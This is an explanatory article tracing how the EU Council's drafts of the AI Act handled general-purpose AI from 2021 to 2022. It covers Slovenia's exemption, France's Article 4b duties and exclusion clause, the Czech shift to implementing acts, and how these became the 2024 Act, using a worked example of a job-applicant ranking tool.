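# How "general-purpose AI" entered the EU AI Act: the Council negotiations of 2021–2022

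## Why did the Commission's 2021 proposal have no place for general-purpose AI?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI), puts duties on the companies and public bodies that develop, sell or use AI systems in the EU. It entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the first version on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments sit, then had to amend and agree on it.

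The Commission's 2021 proposal had no provisions on general-purpose AI systems. The Council's later drafts defined these as AI systems meant to perform generally applicable functions, such as translation or image recognition, in many contexts. Recital 17 of the proposal uses the phrase "general purpose", but in a passage on social scoring by public authorities. Over the next twenty months, the Council's drafters exempted general-purpose systems, then wrote duties for their makers, then left the details to a later act of the Commission.

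Few general models were on sale when the Commission published its text in April 2021. The American company OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model, in mid-2020, and businesses could pay to build products on it. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released a rival, Jurassic-1, in August 2021, and ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022.

Timing explains part of the omission, but the kind of law the Commission chose to write explains more of it. The Commission's public consultation closed on 14 June 2020, the same month OpenAI began to offer GPT-3 to outside developers. But one recital in the proposal mentions suppliers of "pre-trained models", so the Commission's staff knew that companies build on models that other companies have trained.

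### A product-safety law for software

EU law on toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices follows a common pattern, the New Legislative Framework. A manufacturer decides what its product is for and checks it against legal requirements before selling it (conformity assessment). For some products, an independent body must do this check. The manufacturer then attaches the CE mark, which allows the product to be sold throughout the EU, and national authorities monitor the market for dangerous products.

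The Commission applied this pattern to AI. Its web page for the *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) gives the aim as addressing "risks of specific uses of AI" and sorts those uses into four levels. Uses with an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring by public authorities, would be illegal. High-risk systems could go on sale if they met a set of requirements. Limited-risk systems would have disclosure duties, such as making sure people know they are talking to a machine. Everything else was minimal risk and would face no new obligations, though companies could sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

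Nearly all of the law's obligations therefore applied to high-risk systems, as the Commission intended. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* lists the alternatives it had weighed, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system regardless of risk. That last option would have covered general-purpose systems automatically. The Commission rejected it in favour of binding rules for high-risk systems only, arguing that these would keep compliance costs to a minimum. The public consultation drew 1,215 contributions, and most respondents also preferred a risk-based law to blanket regulation, with risks judged sector by sector and case by case.

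### Intended purpose decides the risk class

The Commission also took its test for high-risk systems from product law. It based classification on a system's intended purpose, "in line with existing product safety legislation". According to the memorandum, what a system does is not enough to make it high-risk, because the classification also depends on the specific purpose for which someone uses it. If the maker of a general-purpose system describes it only by its functions, such as translation or image recognition, there is no stated purpose on which to base the classification.

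A system could enter the high-risk class by two routes. It could be a safety component of a product that already needs an independent check, such as a lift or a medical device, or be such a product itself. Or it could appear in Annex III, a list of stand-alone uses in eight areas:

- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity
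- education and vocational training
- employment, including recruitment
- essential services and benefits, including credit scoring
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

The Commission could add uses to Annex III later without a new law, but only within these areas. It could have added a new kind of recruitment software, for example, but not "large language models", because a language model belongs to no area until someone uses it in one.

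The legal definition of intended purpose shows more clearly why general-purpose AI did not fit the proposal. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper that sets Italy's comments beside the Commission's articles, gives the official wording. Intended purpose is the use the provider intends for the system, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Several other definitions depend on this one and have no clear meaning for a system without an intended purpose. A system's "performance" is its ability to achieve its intended purpose. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use for its intended purpose. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is a predictable use outside that purpose. Changing the purpose of a system already on the market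 counts as a "substantial modification", after which the system needs a new conformity assessment.

The requirements themselves also depended on the intended use. Under recital 44, training data should be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete for the use the provider intends. The data should also reflect the people and setting the system will be used with. A company selling a language model for any use could not say which people or setting those were. Even if a court had declared the model high-risk, the company would have had no fixed standard to measure it against.

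The text was unclear about how to treat a system whose maker states no specific purpose. On one reading, the system has no intended purpose in the legal sense, so it can never be high-risk. On another, a maker that offers its model for every use also offers it for recruitment and policing, so the model is high-risk on several grounds. The words "specific context" favour the first reading, but a maker that named recruitment in its advertising would have weakened its own case, since sales material counts as evidence of purpose. Under this test, a company could influence its legal duties by how it described its product, and a vague description was the safest. Italy's officials found the definition somewhat loose and asked, in a comment beside it, whether it should specifically address the objective that a system pursues.

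### The provider carries most of the duties

The second central concept in the proposal is the provider, which is the company, person or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, for money or free of charge. The user is an organisation that operates the system under its own authority, such as an employer or a hospital.

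Providers of high-risk systems would have had to manage risks, control the quality of data, write technical documentation, design the system so that people could oversee it, and make it accurate and secure. They would also have had to run a quality management system, carry out the conformity assessment, enter stand-alone systems in a public EU database, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities. For stand-alone systems other than remote biometric identification, providers would have done the assessment themselves, because the European Commission judged that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. Users would have had lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions, monitor the system's performance and keep records.

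Product law requires one party to be responsible for the finished product, and the Commission wanted the same for AI. Under recital 53, the provider takes responsibility whether or not it designed or developed the system. This works well for a toy or a lift, because the manufacturer can specify and inspect the parts. But AI products often have two makers. An upstream provider makes a general-purpose system, and a downstream provider builds it into a product with a specific use. The proposal used neither term. The upstream company still counted as a provider, since it developed an AI system and marketed it under its own name, but providers had few obligations unless their system was high-risk.

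Article 28 of the proposal treated a distributor, importer, user or other third party as the provider if it sold a high-risk system under its own name, changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modified a high-risk system. In the last two cases, the original provider would no longer count as the provider.

Each of those conditions applied only to a system that was already high-risk or was high-risk when sold. Article 28 had no rule for a company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system outside the high-risk class, which is the usual case with a general-purpose model. Such a company would still have become a provider, through the basic definition or by selling the result under its own name, but Article 28 placed no duty on the company that had sold it the system. Where the article did mention an earlier provider, it released that provider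 from its obligations and did not even require it to hand over documents.

Recital 60 comes closest to filling this gap. In it, the European Commission wrote that third parties in the AI value chain, including suppliers of software, components, data and pre-trained models, "should cooperate, as appropriate, with providers and users" to help them comply. A recital explains a law's articles but creates no obligation by itself, and no article of the proposal made this cooperation mandatory. The recital also did not specify which documents a supplier should share, how quickly, or what would happen if the supplier refused.

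### A worked case: ranking job applicants

Suppose a firm licenses a large language model, a system trained on a great deal of text to generate text. The firm sends instructions to the model over the internet and never sees its inner workings. It uses the model to build a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, then sells the tool to employers under its own brand.

The tool is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment and selection. The European Commission explained in recital 36 that these systems can affect a person's livelihood and perpetuate old patterns of discrimination, for example against women, older people or people with disabilities. The firm developed the tool and sells it under its own name, so the firm is the provider and has the full set of duties. An employer that buys the tool is a user, while the applicants, whom the rules are meant to protect, have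 no role of their own in the scheme.

| Party | Status under the proposal | Main duties | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the language model | Provider of a system with no high-risk purpose | None of the high-risk duties; cooperation "as appropriate" under a non-binding recital | The model's training data, design and tests |
| Firm that builds the ranking tool | Provider of a high-risk system | All the high-risk requirements, conformity assessment, registration, monitoring | Its own software, the tool's results, whatever the maker discloses |
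| Employer | User | Follow instructions, monitor the tool, keep records | Its applicants and the rankings they receive |

Suppose the tool ranks women lower than men with similar records. The firm can discover this by testing the tool on sample applications. It can then adjust its instructions to the model, warn employers, or have a person review each ranking. But it cannot inspect the text the model was trained on, so it cannot trace the bias to its source or show that the training data are representative of applicants. Yet the data requirement applies to the firm, and its technical documentation should describe the data and the training process. The model's maker has that information but no clear duty to share it.

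The firm could ask for the information in its contract. That might work for a large customer, or where several makers compete for business. A small firm buying from a maker with a strong product would have little bargaining power, and the proposal gave it no legal right to the information. But the maker does not know which jobs the tool will be used to fill or who will apply, so putting every duty on the maker would have made a party responsible that was just as badly informed, though about different things.

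The gap did not come from the proposal's territorial scope, which included providers established outside the EU if they sold their systems there or if only the output of their systems was used there. An American model maker could therefore have been covered by the law and still have had almost no obligations under it.

### How the Council took up the text

The Council consists of national ministers, but officials do most of the work on a law before ministers see it. A working party of specialists from every member state goes through the articles. Its text then passes to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, and from there to the ministers. One country holds the presidency for six months at a time. It chairs the meetings and writes the compromise texts, redrafts of the proposal on which the other governments comment, so a change of presidency can change the draft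 considerably. Four countries held the post while the Council worked out its position on the AI Act:

- Portugal, January to June 2021
- Slovenia, July to December 2021
- France, January to June 2022
- the Czech Republic, July to December 2022

The proposal went to the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the Slovenian presidency's progress report of 22 November, describes the early steps. The Portuguese presidency opened the discussion in April. Under the Slovenian presidency, the working party met eight times between July and mid-November while the Commission presented the whole text. Telecommunications ministers also held an informal video conference on 15 October. Eighteen member states sent written comments on the first 29 articles.

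Several governments said that providers would carry most of the obligations, although the boundaries between companies in an AI value chain are often unclear. The presidency listed the division of responsibilities among the matters that needed more work. It also mentioned general-purpose AI by name and described the original provider's difficulty. If another company integrates the provider's system into its own, the provider may have little or no influence over whether the result complies with the law. The firm in the job-applicant case has a different complaint, that it must answer for a model it cannot inspect. Slovenia's drafters focused on the original provider's lack of control and relieved it of duties, but the French presidency would later give it some.

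## How did the Slovenian and French presidencies reach opposite answers?

Slovenia and France both had to address cases where one company makes a general-purpose AI system and another sells a product built on it. Slovenia's drafters gave the maker no duties because it lacks control over its customers. Less than six months later, the French drafters moved part of the compliance work to the maker because they wanted to balance that work better between the two companies.

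### Slovenia's exemption

The Council's table of 18 November 2021 lists France among the states that had sent written comments on the first 29 articles. The Slovenian presidency then wrote a partial compromise text, dated 29 November, and presented it to the working party the next day. The presidency had rewritten Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes but, for lack of time, had left most of the requirements for high-risk systems as the Commission had drafted them.

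The Council of the European Union's November text deals with general-purpose AI in three places. Recital 70a describes such systems as "able to perform generally applicable functions" and lists image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation as examples. The description covers any system whose function is useful in many settings, so both a large language model and a program that only transcribes speech fit it. A new sentence in Article 3(12), which defines intended purpose, provides that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose. This settled the ambiguity in the Commission's proposal in the makers' favour, since a system without an intended purpose cannot be high-risk.

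The third place is Article 52a, which has four paragraphs:

1. Selling, supplying or using a general-purpose system does not by itself make the system subject to the Act.
2. Anyone who sells such a system under their own name, or uses it, for a purpose that the Act regulates becomes the provider.
3. The same applies to anyone who integrates such a system, modified or not, into an AI system with a regulated purpose.
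4. It makes no difference whether the general-purpose system is open source, meaning that anyone may use and change its code.

The second and third paragraphs closed the gap in the Commission's Article 28. The word "uses" extended the new rule to organisations that sell nothing, so a hospital that used a general language model to decide which patients to treat first could have become a provider, with a provider's duties.

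"Any person" is also broad enough to include the original maker. In its progress report of 22 November, the Council of the European Union describes the rule as covering any operator that specifies an intended purpose and markets the system for it. A maker that advertised its model for recruitment would therefore have been the provider of a high-risk system. It could have avoided any obligations by selling the same model without mentioning recruitment, so vague marketing was still the safest course.

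The exemption covered more than the high-risk rules. The first paragraph refers to the provisions of the Act as a whole, and recital 70a to "any of the requirements or obligations". On its face, this also exempted makers from the disclosure duties in Article 52. The recital included a request that makers cooperate, "as appropriate", with the companies that build on their systems, but Article 52a had no matching paragraph, so the request was no more binding than the Commission's had been.

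The progress report's reason was that the maker lacks influence over compliance. This is a good argument where compliance depends on how customers use a system, but a weaker one where it depends on training data, known faults and test results, which the maker controls. Article 52a did not distinguish between the two cases and made the downstream provider responsible for both.

A commenter in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, thought that the exemption weakened the Act but also made it possible to impose requirements on general-purpose systems alone. The exemption's drafters may not have intended this, but the French presidency imposed such requirements the following May.

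### France changes course

Under the French presidency, the working party discussed the Slovenian text in detail on 11 January 2022. Most governments then sent comments on the second half of the law, which included Article 52a. The Council's table of 11 February lists 21 of them.

The French presidency at first built on the Slovenian article. It issued its redraft in instalments under a single title. The instalment of 3 February on Articles 16 to 29, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), lists people who must take on a provider's duties, including anyone who meets the conditions of Article 52a(2). The presidency dropped Slovenia's solution at some point in the next three months.

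The instalment of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022, document 9029/22), deletes Article 52a and recital 70a. It adds a definition, recital 12aa and a Title IA containing Articles 4a to 4c. The working party discussed it on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

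The presidency gave its reasons in the note and in a progress report three days later. According to the Council of the European Union's report, the changes were meant to balance the obligations of general-purpose providers against those of the providers of high-risk systems likely to use their products. The presidency wanted "a fair distribution of responsibilities" and for all companies in the chain to compete on equal terms. Neither document names a government that asked for the change or describes a harm that the Slovenian text would have allowed.

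The order of the work may also have mattered. By May, France had redrafted Articles 8 to 85 and made several of the high-risk requirements less strict. It could then pick the requirements that a model's maker might reasonably meet from a finished list. Slovenia had never reached those articles, so a full exemption was much easier to write.

### The trigger: what a system may be used for

The French definition, Article 3(1b), repeats Slovenia's list of functions with one change. It covers systems "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", whereas the Slovenian recital was based only on what a system could do. Such a system may also be used in many contexts and built into many other systems. A model trained solely to screen job applications would fall outside the definition, even if it could do other things, and the company that trained it would be an ordinary high-risk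 provider.

Article 4a requires general-purpose systems to comply only with the Act's prohibitions, the disclosure duties in Article 52, and Article 4b. This restored the disclosure duties, which Slovenia's wording had put in doubt. The same rules apply if the system is sold as a pre-trained model that the customer fine-tunes (trains further on its own data).

Article 4b applied to general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" or as components of them. The Commission's proposal had treated a system as high-risk if its provider intended it for a listed use. Article 4b was much wider, because it was enough that someone could put the system to such a use. A question-answering language model can help to mark exams, assess loan applications or summarise evidence for a judge, and a translation system can form part of a tool for examining asylum claims. The draft set no minimum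 likelihood of such use and no minimum number of users, so nearly every capable general-purpose system would have met the test.

Article 4b(6) applies the same idea to the requirements. Wherever they mention the intended purpose, the maker must read it as "possible use" as a high-risk system or component. A provider of recruitment software tests its product for recruitment, but the maker of a language model would have had to consider recruitment, credit, policing, border control and every other listed use the model might serve.

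Three other phrases made this less daunting. Article 4b allows the maker to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Council of the EU's consolidated draft of 15 June, *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022, 10069/22), limits risk management to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It also requires training data to be error-free and complete only "to the best extent possible". Even so, it is hard to see how a maker could have shown that its data represented the people affected by uses it had not chosen.

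### What the maker would have had to do

The French drafters applied most of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems:

| Article | Subject | Applied to general-purpose systems? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identifying, testing for and reducing risks | Yes |
| 10 | Quality of training and test data, including checks for bias | Yes |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Yes |
| 12 | Automatic logs of the system's operation | No |
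| 13 | Transparency | In part: instructions for use, but no duty to make the system's workings clear enough for users to interpret its output |
| 14 | Human oversight | No |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Yes |

The presidency did not explain the two omissions, but they fit its idea of a fair split of duties. Logs record what happens while a system is in use, and the people who oversee it work for the organisation that uses it. The May draft still required the maker to describe human oversight measures in its instructions, which was not quite consistent with this split. The June draft removed that requirement.

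The maker also had duties as a provider. Before putting the system on the market, it would check its own documentation against the requirements and confirm that its development process matched that documentation, without review by an outside body. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the system. After that, it had to monitor the system's performance, correct any failure to comply, and prove compliance if a national authority asked. It would keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years. A maker outside the EU that had no importer would appoint a representative in the EU.

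Article 4b's list leaves out several of the usual duties. The maker would not have needed a quality management system, which the presidency had identified as one of the main costs for very small companies. It would have had to fix any fault it found in its model, but not to report serious incidents or tell authorities when a system did not comply.

Article 4b(5) did the most to address the downstream provider's complaint. It required the maker to cooperate with companies that planned to use its system for a high-risk purpose and to give them "the necessary information" to meet their own obligations. In the Commission's and Slovenia's texts, this had been a request in a recital. The French version was binding, but it protected trade secrets and intellectual property "as appropriate". It set no deadline and did not specify who would decide whether a document was necessary or secret.

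### Two ways out

Article 4c, the exclusion clause, exempted makers from Article 4b if they had explicitly ruled out any high-risk uses in the instructions or other information that came with the system. A line in the terms of use might have been enough, and no authority had to approve it.

The maker had to exclude these uses in good faith, and the exclusion was not justified if the maker had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". The draft did not indicate whether general knowledge that misuse was likely counted as a sufficient reason, or only specific evidence, such as a customer's announcement that it sells recruitment software. Any company that sells a language model to thousands of customers has reason to think that some of them will ignore the instructions, so hardly any maker of a popular model could have used the clause if general knowledge counted. Almost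 any maker could have used it if specific evidence was required.

Under the third paragraph, a maker that later detected "statistically significant trends of market misuse", or heard of them from someone else, had to take all necessary measures to prevent further misuse. A trend is statistically significant when it is unlikely to be due to chance, so misuse by a single employer would not have triggered the duty. The draft did not provide the count of cases or the baseline for comparison that a test of significance requires.

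The clause also did not require makers that relied on it to look for misuse, because the duty to monitor a system after sale came from Article 4b, which no longer applied to them. It made no distinction between makers that run their models on their own servers, who can see some of what customers do and close their accounts, and makers that have published their models for download, who can do neither.

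The other exemption, in a new paragraph of Article 55a, freed micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from Article 4b altogether. Under the EU definition, these are companies with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. These companies did not have to exclude high-risk uses or act in good faith, and they had no duty to cooperate with downstream providers.

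The exemption is hard to reconcile with the presidency's own reasoning. A laboratory with 200 staff can train a model that hundreds of other companies build on, and each of them would need the same information from it as from a large maker. Small companies further down the chain had no comparable relief. A firm with fewer than ten staff that sold high-risk software could skip the quality management system but had to meet all the other requirements. In a chain of two small companies, the downstream provider would have had all the obligations, as under the Slovenian text.

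### The job-applicant case under both texts

In the case of the firm that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on another company's language model, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system under both drafts and has all of a provider's duties. The position of the model's maker varies:

| Draft and type of maker | Maker's duties | What the firm can demand by law |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenian text, any maker | None | Nothing |
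| French text, large maker that permits high-risk uses | All of Article 4b | The information it needs to comply, subject to trade secrets |
| French text, large maker that validly excludes them | To act on significant trends of misuse | Nothing |
| French text, small or medium-sized maker | None under Article 4b | Nothing |

Suppose again that the tool ranks women lower than men with similar records. Under the Slovenian text, as under the Commission's proposal, the firm can ask the maker for help, but the maker may refuse.

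Under the French text, a large maker that permits high-risk uses must already have examined its training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Because recruitment is one of the model's possible uses, the maker cannot ignore bias against female applicants. The firm can ask for the results and use them in its own documentation, but it must still test the finished tool because its own instructions to the model may introduce bias. If the maker regards the composition of its training data as a trade secret, the firm may receive a summary that does not let it trace the fault.

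If the maker has excluded high-risk uses, the firm breaks the instructions whenever it sells the tool. It still has a provider's duties but loses its right to information. Its sales also add to the misuse that the maker may eventually have to stop, perhaps by cutting off the firm's access. A careful firm would look for another supplier, but the French draft did not oblige any maker to permit high-risk uses.

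The two texts also differ if the employer skips the firm and asks the language model directly to rank the applicants. Under Article 52a the employer was clearly the provider, since it used a general-purpose system for a regulated purpose. France deleted that rule, leaving only an entry in the February list for anyone who makes a system high-risk by modifying its intended purpose. But the May redraft left unchanged Slovenia's sentence in Article 3(12), under which a general-purpose system has no intended purpose to modify. The employer could therefore have argued that it was only a user, with much lighter duties.

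## What did the Czech presidency change, and what did the Council adopt in December 2022?

The Czech presidency inherited a text that put most of the high-risk requirements directly on the makers of general-purpose systems. It kept Title IA and its three articles, including the exclusion clause, but removed the list of requirements. The Commission would instead use a later implementing act to decide how the requirements should apply. An implementing act is a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a law, subject to a vote by a committee of member states.

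### A late subject

In June 2022, Czech officials prepared the Council of the European Union's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) for a working party meeting on 5 July. They wanted ministers to agree on a position in December and asked governments for direction on four open issues:

- the definition of an AI system
- the classification of high-risk systems
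- governance and enforcement
- the exclusion of national security

Each issue came with numbered options. General-purpose AI was not among the issues, and the July draft that followed did not change France's requirements for its makers.

Governments disagreed about which techniques count as AI, and about when a system's output matters so little to a decision that the system should not be high-risk. On both points, the Czech presidency's July draft set a general rule and left the details to implementing acts. The presidency later took the same approach to Title IA.

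### Germany's questions

Governments had until 2 September to comment on the July draft. Germany commented at some length on Article 4b, in a document the Council of the European Union circulated on 19 September. German officials pointed out that nobody had the task of deciding whether a general-purpose system "may be used" as a high-risk one. If makers decided for themselves, the officials wrote, they could avoid the rules by adding a disclaimer to their terms, such as "Not intended for high-risk uses as defined by the EU's AI Act". They asked whether the presidency saw this risk too. Article 4c already let makers exempt themselves this way if they acted in good faith, but Germany left the rows for comments on that article blank.

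Germany also found gaps in Article 4b(5), the duty to give information to downstream providers. It read the paragraph as covering only cases where a second company gives the system a more specific purpose. It asked what would happen if the original maker later did this itself, and wanted the text to require full compliance in that case, including a conformity assessment. It also asked about users who are not providers, such as someone who uses a general image-recognition system to analyse job applicants' photos. Slovenia's Article 52a, since deleted, had covered such users.

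Italian officials commented on subjects such as automatic logs and insurance companies in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), but left every row on Articles 4a to 4c blank.

### The September draft

The Council's draft of 23 September contains the main change. General-purpose systems that may be used as high-risk systems, or as parts of them, would have to meet the requirements in Title III, Chapter 2 only once implementing acts applied. The Commission would have to adopt these acts within 18 months of the law's entry into force. It would "specify and adapt" the requirements, taking account of what is technically feasible and how the market and the technology develop. The presidency said it wanted to fit the requirements to the characteristics of general-purpose systems. Its note does not name any government that had asked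 for the change.

This set of requirements was wider than France's, because Chapter 2 includes the rules on automatic logs, human oversight and interpretable output that France had left out. But the burden on makers would not necessarily have grown, because the Commission could adapt each requirement to what a maker can do. The drafters forgot to adjust Article 4b(6), which still limited references to Chapter 2 to "the requirements set out in the present Article". That limit had worked when Article 4b had its own shorter list, but it stopped having any effect once the article referred to the whole chapter.

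The presidency tightened the exclusion clause in two places. Under the French wording, a maker qualified if it had excluded "any" high-risk uses, which a lawyer might have read to mean that excluding one was enough. The new text required it to exclude "all" high-risk uses. The drafters also deleted "statistically significant trends", so a single case of misuse could now oblige a maker to act. The maker's response had to be proportionate to the scale of the misuse and the seriousness of the risk. If a maker learned that one employer was ranking applicants with its model, it might have had to close that customer's account, but probably not to redesign the model. Makers that relied on the clause still had no duty to look for misuse.

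The September draft also narrowed the exemption for small and medium-sized companies. The presidency wanted to stop larger companies from avoiding Article 4b by using smaller partner or linked companies, meaning firms they have substantial ownership ties with. Independent small and medium-sized makers would still have been exempt.

### Denmark, Belgium and the October draft

On 10 October, the Council of the European Union circulated comments in which Belgium backed several Danish proposals. The presidency accepted one that let makers of general-purpose systems sign up to voluntary codes of conduct and join regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under an authority's supervision.

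A more ambitious proposal dealt with cases where a maker could not share information without revealing trade secrets. The downstream provider would rely on the maker's entry in the EU database and would not have to repeat the whole conformity assessment. Only the authorities would see the sensitive material. In the job-applicant case, the firm could have pointed to the maker's assessment of its training data without seeing the data. This would have saved the firm some work, but it would not have helped it trace a bias against women to its source.

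Belgium and Denmark also wanted to oblige the Commission to specify, within 18 months, what information makers must share. They suggested that these rules account for how likely a general-purpose system was to contribute to harm, using criteria such as how widely it was used and whether its effects were reversible. The Council's final text contains neither the database solution nor this obligation. It provides only that the Commission "may" specify the information.

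The Council of the European Union's draft of 19 October made smaller changes. The Commission would also have to consider the "specificities of the AI value chain", meaning how the companies involved depend on one another. The presidency deleted a reference to technical standards in Article 4b(1), which Germany had criticised for making voluntary standards sound compulsory. It also added breaches by general-purpose providers to the list of infringements that lead to fines, after the September draft had left them out by mistake. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, fines under the agreed text could reach €20 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover.

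### What the Council adopted

One timing problem remained in October. The technical requirements would wait for implementing acts, but the maker's own duties as a provider, such as checking its system's compliance and attaching the CE mark, would not. A maker might have had to certify that it met requirements the Commission had not yet written. In the final text, which the Council of the European Union issued on 25 November, both sets of duties start together:

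| Rule for makers of general-purpose systems | When it starts |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices and disclosure duties | When the Act applies |
| Cooperation with downstream providers, including "the necessary information" | When the Act applies |
| Technical requirements in Title III, Chapter 2 | When the implementing acts apply |
| Self-assessment, CE mark, registration, monitoring and corrective action | When the implementing acts apply |

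The 18-month deadline is for adopting the implementing acts, so the Commission could have given companies more time before the acts applied. The text has no fallback for a missed deadline.

The final definition of intended purpose also omits Slovenia's sentence that general-purpose systems have none. This partly answers Germany's question about the applicants' photos, because an employer that used a general system for recruitment could no longer argue that the system had no purpose to change. Article 23a sets out when companies other than the original provider take on a provider's responsibilities.

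### Who would have had the final say?

In a note to ministers, the member states' ambassadors gave a political reason for the implementing act. It would ensure that member states "keep the final say" on how the requirements apply. Article 4b prescribes the examination procedure, which only partly supports this claim.

The Commission drafts the act and puts it to a committee of national officials. If a qualified majority (at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population) votes in favour, the Commission must adopt the act. If a qualified majority votes against, the Commission may not adopt it, but it can revise the draft or take it to an appeal committee, where member states vote again. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can often adopt the act, but not if more than half of the committee's members oppose it or if it concerns the protection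 of human health or safety.

Governments could therefore have blocked a text they disliked, but they could not have written one themselves. A veto would also have favoured the makers, because the technical requirements would never have taken effect without an implementing act. Governments that wanted no such duties could have kept voting down drafts, while those that wanted strict duties would have needed the Commission to propose them.

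The European Parliament would have had no vote. It could have objected that a draft exceeded the Commission's powers, but could not have blocked the act for being too weak. The Council text, by contrast, provides for delegated acts to change the list of high-risk uses, and either the Parliament or the Council can veto those.

The ambassadors also told ministers that the Commission would base the implementing act on a consultation and a detailed impact assessment, though Article 4b requires neither.

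There was still a good case for waiting, because nobody had shown how a maker could meet the French data requirement for every possible use. With more time, the Commission could have worked out a feasible version and updated it without a new law. But makers would not have known their main duties until well after the law entered into force.

### The job-applicant case under the adopted text

The firm that sells the ranking tool still has all of a provider's duties. How much help it gets depends on the model's maker and on whether the Commission acts on time.

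If the maker is large and permits high-risk uses, the firm can demand the information it needs as soon as the Act applies. For example, if the firm's tool ranks women lower than men with similar records, the firm can ask what the maker knows about bias in the model. But until the implementing acts apply, the maker has no duty to examine its training data for bias or document the results, so it can honestly answer that it has run no such tests. Once those acts apply, the maker must meet whatever version of the data requirement the Commission has written.

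The Commission's 2021 proposal left two years between the law's entry into force and the start of the high-risk rules. On that timetable, an implementing act adopted on time would have been in place before the firm's duties began. If the Commission had been late or the committee had rejected its draft, the firm would have been fully responsible for a model whose maker had only a duty to cooperate.

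As under the French text, the firm has no right to information if the maker has validly excluded all high-risk uses or is an independent small or medium-sized company. But a maker that relies on the exclusion must now act if it learns of this one firm's high-risk use.

### Agreed before ChatGPT, adopted after it

The ambassadors, meeting in Coreper, agreed unanimously on 18 November to send the text to ministers without changes. Some reports, including Agence Europe's, give this as the date of adoption, but ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December, according to the Council's press release (*Council of EU*, 2022). The drafters had therefore finished Title IA before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers did not reopen it in the six days between the release and adoption.

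Germany supported the text but, in a statement that the Council attached to it, called for improvements in the coming negotiations with the Parliament. The statement referred to written comments of 8 November. EURACTIV (2023) obtained several German documents, including an internal paper of 2 December for the German parliament. The more recent documents include a warning that the rules could cause "investment and innovation attentisms" among makers of general-purpose systems, meaning that companies would put off investing. Germany had asked in September how to stop makers from avoiding the rules, so by the end of the year it was worried that the text would regulate them too little and also create too much uncertainty.

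ChatGPT would have fitted the adopted definition, which lists question answering among its examples. OpenAI would have had to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine. OpenAI's other duties would have depended on whether someone might use the system in a listed high-risk area and whether the company had excluded such uses. Title IA had no rules for harms outside those areas, such as a chatbot helping someone write malicious software.

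### What became of these clauses

During the final negotiations in 2023, the Council of the European Union set its Article 4b beside the Parliament's Article 28b on foundation models, large models that other companies can adapt to many tasks. It described both as attempts to share responsibilities more fairly among the companies involved. The final Act, Regulation 2024/1689, replaced Title IA with a chapter closer to the Parliament's approach:

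| Council's general approach, 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Duties apply to general-purpose systems | Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, the trained components on which systems run |
| Technical requirements depend on possible high-risk uses | Basic duties apply whatever the use, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risks |
| The Commission may specify what information makers must share | Article 53 and an annex list what makers must tell downstream providers |
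| Main duties wait for implementing acts | Duties are in the law itself, with a code of practice to help makers comply |
| Small and medium-sized makers are exempt | No general exemption by size, but partial relief for open-source models |

The systemic-risk tier covers harms that Title IA missed. The law presumes that a model is in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The maker must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act keeps the Czech presidency's use of implementing acts as a fallback that the Commission can use to set common rules if the code of practice is late or inadequate.

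Article 25 keeps part of the exclusion clause. A company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. This answers Germany's question about the employer. The original provider must help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 omits the Council's conditions that the exclusion be in good faith and that the provider act on misuse. Even when the exception applies, the model's maker must still inform downstream providers under Article 53.

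The duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Makers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In 2026, legislators passed an omnibus package of amendments meant to simplify the Act, which postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027. In late 2026, a firm that builds a ranking tool on a newly released commercial model is therefore already entitled to information from the model's maker, but its own high-risk duties will not apply for another year.

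## Who lobbied over upstream providers, and how good were their arguments?

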